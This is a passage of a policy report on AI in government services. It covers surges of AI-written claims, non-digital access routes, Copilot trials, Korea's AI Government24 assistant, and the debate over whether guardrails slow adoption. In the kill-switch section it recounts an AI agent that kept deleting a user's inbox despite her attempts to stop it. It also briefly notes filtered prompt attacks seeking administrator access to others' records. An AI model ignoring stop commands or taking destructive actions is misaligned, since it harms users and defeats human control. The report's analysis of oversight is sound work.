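*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports on a search for similar surges in 12 countries. From 2,288 services, the researchers kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source blamed AI. In 87% of these cases, people were using AI to write text, not sending agents through government websites. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

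### Handling more claims without new obstacles

Agencies can reduce demand fastest by making it harder to apply, for example by charging fees, requiring appointments or closing online channels. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already added such obstacles in 17% of the cases they studied. Australia considered charging for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. These measures have worked in earlier surges, but they deter poorer and less confident people most and may barely affect someone with a good AI agent.

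The right response to AI-driven demand depends on who benefits from a request. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) distinguishes requests that mainly help the person making them, such as benefit claims, from requests that also help others, such as pothole reports, and from disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as those over planning. AI could give one side of a planning dispute an advantage. When an eligible person finally claims a benefit, she gets money the government had already promised her, and other claimants lose only time in the queue.

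Better first decisions may be the most effective way for a benefits office to reduce appeals. In the first three months of 2026, the tribunal cleared 59% of its 28,000 cases at a hearing, and claimants won 60% of those. The department could have settled these roughly 9,900 claims earlier where it had the evidence.

The office could also change the appeal form to include a few fields for the disputed figure, the correct figure and the evidence. Staff would then start from the same short summary whether a lawyer, a chatbot or the claimant wrote it. Claimants could still attach long documents. Some British ombudsmen are introducing length limits for complaints, according to UA.News' summary of a Guardian report. A strict limit saves reading time but could shut out someone with a complicated illness, so staff should be able to waive it.

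Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking users' digital identity, which makes it possible to limit each person to one open appeal per decision. This limit stops mass submissions but not very long ones, such as the 4,000-page letters some German social courts have received. In a quarter of the cases studied, governments had introduced AI tools to cope with submissions, mostly for one step of the work.

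Some applications are unnecessary. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO Vector, suggests paying eligible people automatically. If the tax office already has the woman's income and the population register has her address, the office could offer her the rent benefit before she asks. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such redesigns can take years and often need new laws, so they will not clear this year's backlog.

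### People who cannot or will not go online

Digital identity and online forms don't help people who have no smartphone or don't trust the government's app. They need a phone number on every letter and a service counter they can get to. Staff must be able to take a claim or an appeal, see the file, and record a correction with the same legal effect as one made online. Deadlines should run from the day the person calls, and there must be a way to prove identity without an app.

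The cost is manageable if few people need this route. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 of a million claimants each make two half-hour calls a year. Those calls would take 50,000 hours, or the time of 40 advisers who each spend 1,250 hours a year on the phone. In-person visits would cost more.

People who avoid the website may still have AI used on their case, because an adviser may type their answers into the same system that the online form feeds. Paper letters therefore need the same notice about AI as emails. People who object to AI itself need the right to have an official decide their case, which a telephone line does not give them.

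Several governments guarantee a non-digital route by law, though the guarantees vary:

- **Spain's** Law 39/2015 lets individuals choose whether to deal with the administration electronically, although regulations can require some groups to do so.
- **Schleswig-Holstein's** constitution promises access to authorities in person, in writing and electronically, and forbids putting anyone at a disadvantage for their choice.
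- **The Brussels region's** 2024 ordinance requires public bodies to keep a counter, a telephone service and a postal route, unless the burden would be disproportionate.
- **Denmark** makes digital post the default but lets people who cannot use it apply for exemption and receive paper letters.

In France, the protection comes partly from a 2022 ruling by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The court said the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it offered help and an alternative to people who could not complete them. The UK has no general right of this kind, although equality law requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

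A telephone route also protects people who normally use the website. When a cyber-attack in 2026 forced DWP systems offline, claimants could not use the online services for days, and the government moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The department said it was still making regular payments, but some claimants reported late or missing money. The reassigned staff could help only as far as they knew the benefit rules and could reach the records without the failed systems.

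## Do guardrails slow a government's adoption of AI?

Appeals, audit logs and staffed phone lines cost money and take time to set up, so a government that requires them may adopt AI in its services later than one that does not. Some controls have caused delays, while others were in place during very fast growth. How much a delay matters depends on what the AI delivers.

### What the trials measured

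Between September and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The figure comes from 7,115 survey replies. Respondents chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

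The trial had no comparison group, and the people who replied were probably keener than most. Of these, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day. At the Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, Microsoft's usage data showed that only about 30% of licence holders used it on a typical working day.

The Department for Business and Trade also studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked users to keep a diary for a week and received 300 that it could analyse. The evaluators then corrected the users' estimates of time saved, counting time as lost if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

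The evaluators also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five without it, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
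| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, the exact numbers mean little, but a study that measured only minutes would have recorded the slides as a success.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity. Some users spent it on more strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. This does not contradict the 26-minute saving, because the department did not set out to measure productivity and collected little data on it. Both studies also tested models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

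South Korea has reached far more people. On 9 March 2026 its interior ministry began a pilot of AI Government24, a chat assistant on the national portal for certificates and benefits. By 20 June it had handled 30.46 million queries from 28.48 million "cumulative users", according to a ministry briefing that 김 reported in *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화*. That is about one query per user, so the ministry was presumably counting visits, not different people. Users applied for 11.58 million of the 21.10 million services the assistant recommended, or 54.9%, according to a second report by the same news agency, Newspim.

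The 54.9% figure measures use, and the benefit is less clear. Keywords, such as the name of a certificate, made up 93% of the queries, so many of these people would probably have found the right form with the old search box. A reporter for Dong-Ilbo's *이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026) asked the assistant about childbirth support in one district of Seoul. It named two services but missed national benefits for parents of newborns.

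For tools that do more than answer questions, most of the 2026 figures come from the agencies that use them. Cognizant (2026), a technology company that sells AI services, collects several of these figures. In Beijing's Haidian district, an AI agent routes more than 500,000 complaints a year to government departments, with a reported accuracy above 95%. At 95%, it would misdirect about 25,000 a year, which may still be fewer than human operators did. In Guangzhou's Baiyun district, one person now oversees the sorting of more than 3,000 complaints a day, a job that used to take ten people. If that person checked every complaint in an eight-hour day, they would have less than ten seconds for each.

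The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses automated tools to gather medical records and organise the evidence for disability claims. The average processing time fell from 141.5 days to about 81. The tools may have contributed, but without a comparison group, the drop could also reflect extra staff or simpler claims. In April, members of Congress questioned officials about accuracy.

Magesh and colleagues' 2026 test in Colorado included a comparison and found no measurable time saving. But its tool only drafted questions, so the result may not apply to agents that gather evidence themselves.

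### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

*The Agentic State* (2025), by Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and colleagues, argues for adopting AI quickly. It holds that delay itself does harm, and that procedures designed for paper and office hours make it harder to improve services. The retyping of Pension Credit claims in Britain is a good example of such a procedure.

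Delaying a launch can do a surprising amount of harm. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and an agent would shorten the wait by 60 days, about the same as the American improvement. A six-month review before launch would make 60,000 people wait 60 days longer, a total of 3.6 million days. Now suppose that, without the review, the agent would have wrongly refused an extra 1% of those claims. If each of these 600 people won an appeal after eight months, they would wait about 144,000 extra days in total. In waiting time alone, the review would do 25 times as much harm as the errors it prevented.

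This calculation changes if the agent has a systematic fault. With these numbers, the review is worthwhile once it prevents wrong refusals for a quarter of claimants. Robodebt far exceeded that level, raising unlawful debts in about three quarters of its online cases. Many people also never appeal, so their loss lasts much longer than eight months. But a lawyer could have found Robodebt's fault in an afternoon, so a review doesn't need six months to catch a fault like that.

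Xavier takes a middle position, which he calls adaptive risk management. Governments face an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They may lock in poor rules by acting early, but people may get hurt if they wait for proof. He therefore wants public bodies to sort AI uses by risk, decide in advance which events will trigger stricter controls, and review the arrangements every three or six months.

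A benefits office could start by letting an agent only collect documents. Once officials had checked 300 of its draft approvals and found no errors, the agent could approve small claims by itself. If it ever showed one claimant's file to another claimant, it would go back to only collecting documents.

Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested his framework. One weakness is that good results on small claims are weak evidence that the agent can handle complicated ones. Another is that the officials who judge the evidence may be the same people who want to expand the agent's role. Advocates of speed could accept much of the framework, though they would probably give the agent more authority at the start and withdraw it after a failure.

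Some critics object to certain uses of AI however well the system performs. Green's demand for public approval of each high-stakes system leaves room for such objections. Someone who thinks an AI system should never decide whether a disabled person keeps her income would support a rule against it, whatever the effect on the speed of adoption. Such a rule need not slow other uses of AI. The UAE combines its red line on livelihoods with an ambitious adoption target, although it has not yet shown that it can meet the target.

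### Where controls have cost time

The most direct figure on paperwork comes from New South Wales, where the old risk assessment could take 40 hours or more to fill in. That is a week or more of one officer's time, which is a nuisance for a small tool but minor for a year-long project. The figure does not include any time a project spends waiting for a committee to approve it.

South Korea had a security rule designed for office work. Officials in central ministries could not easily open internal documents outside the office, which often delayed reports and approvals, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Document Transfers Were Difficult... Rigid Government Administration Transformed by AI*. In April 2026, the government announced a service that removed much of this delay by letting officials share the documents by smartphone.

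The timing of checks also affects how much they slow adoption. Since July, Korean officials have been able to build prototypes in an "AI Government Lab", which generates a working version in two or three minutes. Other staff verify and refine a prototype before any office uses it, as Herald Business' *Civil servants' AI tools take shape in government's new 'AI Lab'* explains. In less than three weeks, 31 people registered 38 projects, including a map of disaster alerts. Requiring a full review before the first prototype would probably have discouraged many of them. But the projects were still being tested, so these figures don't show how quickly officials can put a safe tool into service.

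Unclear rules can slow people down too. In the British business department's pilot, many users who were unsure of the policy said they had been too cautious. Some confused Microsoft 365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, another tool available to them. The cross-government trial also found that worries about security and sensitive data reduced the benefits in a minority of cases. These are users' own accounts, but they suggest that a one-page list of what staff may put into each tool could increase use.

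Technical guardrails can delay answers by seconds, which matters on a public website. In Korea, 18.7% of AI Government24's users gave up while waiting for an answer. People with a specific request, such as a land record, often left if nothing appeared within six seconds. The assistant filters abuse and attacks, and does not answer when its confidence is low. The ministry's reported figures do not include how much of the wait these checks caused. Britain's GOV.UK Chat team also faces a trade-off between faster answers and safety checks.

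Keeping control of data may mean accepting a weaker model. South Korea plans to launch a public chatbot on 15 December, partly to keep national data out of foreign hands. According to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, the science minister said its technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, though this was a political estimate rather than a test result.

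### The missing kill switch

A kill switch stops an agent immediately. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, illustrates why people want one with the case of a director of alignment at Meta whose agent began deleting her entire inbox. It kept going despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

PYMNTS reported that more than half of US federal agencies were planning pilots of AI agents, but fewer than a third had oversight frameworks or a documented kill switch. The figures come from a March 2026 survey reported in Market Connections' two-page white paper, *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026). ServiceNow, which sells software for managing AI agents, sponsored the paper. The paper recommends that agencies put oversight on a single platform, the kind of product ServiceNow sells.

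Government Executive, whose parent company also owns Market Connections, reports in *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) that the survey covered just over 200 technology executives. Of these, 53% said their agencies were exploring agents or planning pilots, and 29% reported a documented kill switch procedure. These are shares of respondents, not agencies, and several respondents may work for the same agency. The published figures also don't show how the two groups overlap, so they don't establish that most agencies planning agents lack a kill switch.

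An agency that is only exploring AI agents has nothing to switch off yet. A missing kill switch would be worrying among the 15% of respondents (about 30) that had fully or partly implemented agents, but the white paper does not report how many of them lacked one.

Most of the survey's respondents reported some controls, with 89% saying their agencies required logs of all AI actions and 84% reporting documented policies for escalating problems. Yet only 8% had a defined framework for responding to incidents. Such different answers to related questions suggest that the wording mattered. MeriTalk reported on a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers in which 94% felt prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined human review or escalation.

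### Agencies with and without controls

Neither survey's published results compare how fast agencies with and without controls adopted agents. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret. An agency may write a kill switch procedure because it already runs agents, which would make controls appear to speed up adoption.

The executives mostly point to other obstacles. In the MeriTalk survey, 91% expected redesigning the way people work to be harder than deploying the technology. Market Connections says many agencies are unable to move AI agents out of testing, and calls poor data the deeper barrier. Its figures do not show how many pilots agencies abandoned or whether a control was the reason.

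Some people believe guardrails help adoption. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* lists them among the things that enable Korea's government to use AI, alongside data and skilled staff. The America First Policy Institute argues that unsolved security problems have kept American companies and the government from using agents fully. Guardrails could plausibly help, since an official who could lose her job over a leak may refuse any tool without clear protections. But both sources offer expert judgement, not measurements of the effect.

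US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Federal AI rules existed throughout and did not stop this growth, though it might have been faster without them. The figures are self-reported and predate the April 2026 deadline for the current safeguards on high-impact uses.

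Earlier rules may have done little to slow adoption because agencies often did not follow them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) describes the implementation of three earlier federal directives and laws on AI as weak and inconsistent. A requirement that an agency ignores can't have delayed its projects much, although it may have produced some paperwork.

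AI Government24 shows that some guardrails are compatible with rapid growth. The ministry filtered attacks from the first day, including a request for administrator access to other people's recent applications. It also masked personal data and deleted it after each conversation. These protections run automatically, so no official had to approve each answer. About 2.6% of queries were abusive or otherwise improper, and the ministry said in June that no answer had caused a problem.

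The government announced plans for ethics standards and impact assessments for public-sector AI only in August, as 박 (2026) reported in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. The pilot had already launched, so it can't show whether a slower control such as an impact assessment would have delayed it. The pilot was also fairly low-risk, because the assistant recommended forms and people applied for themselves. In December the ministry plans to let people obtain documents such as proof of residence within the chat. They will have to verify their identity but will no longer need to fill in an application form.
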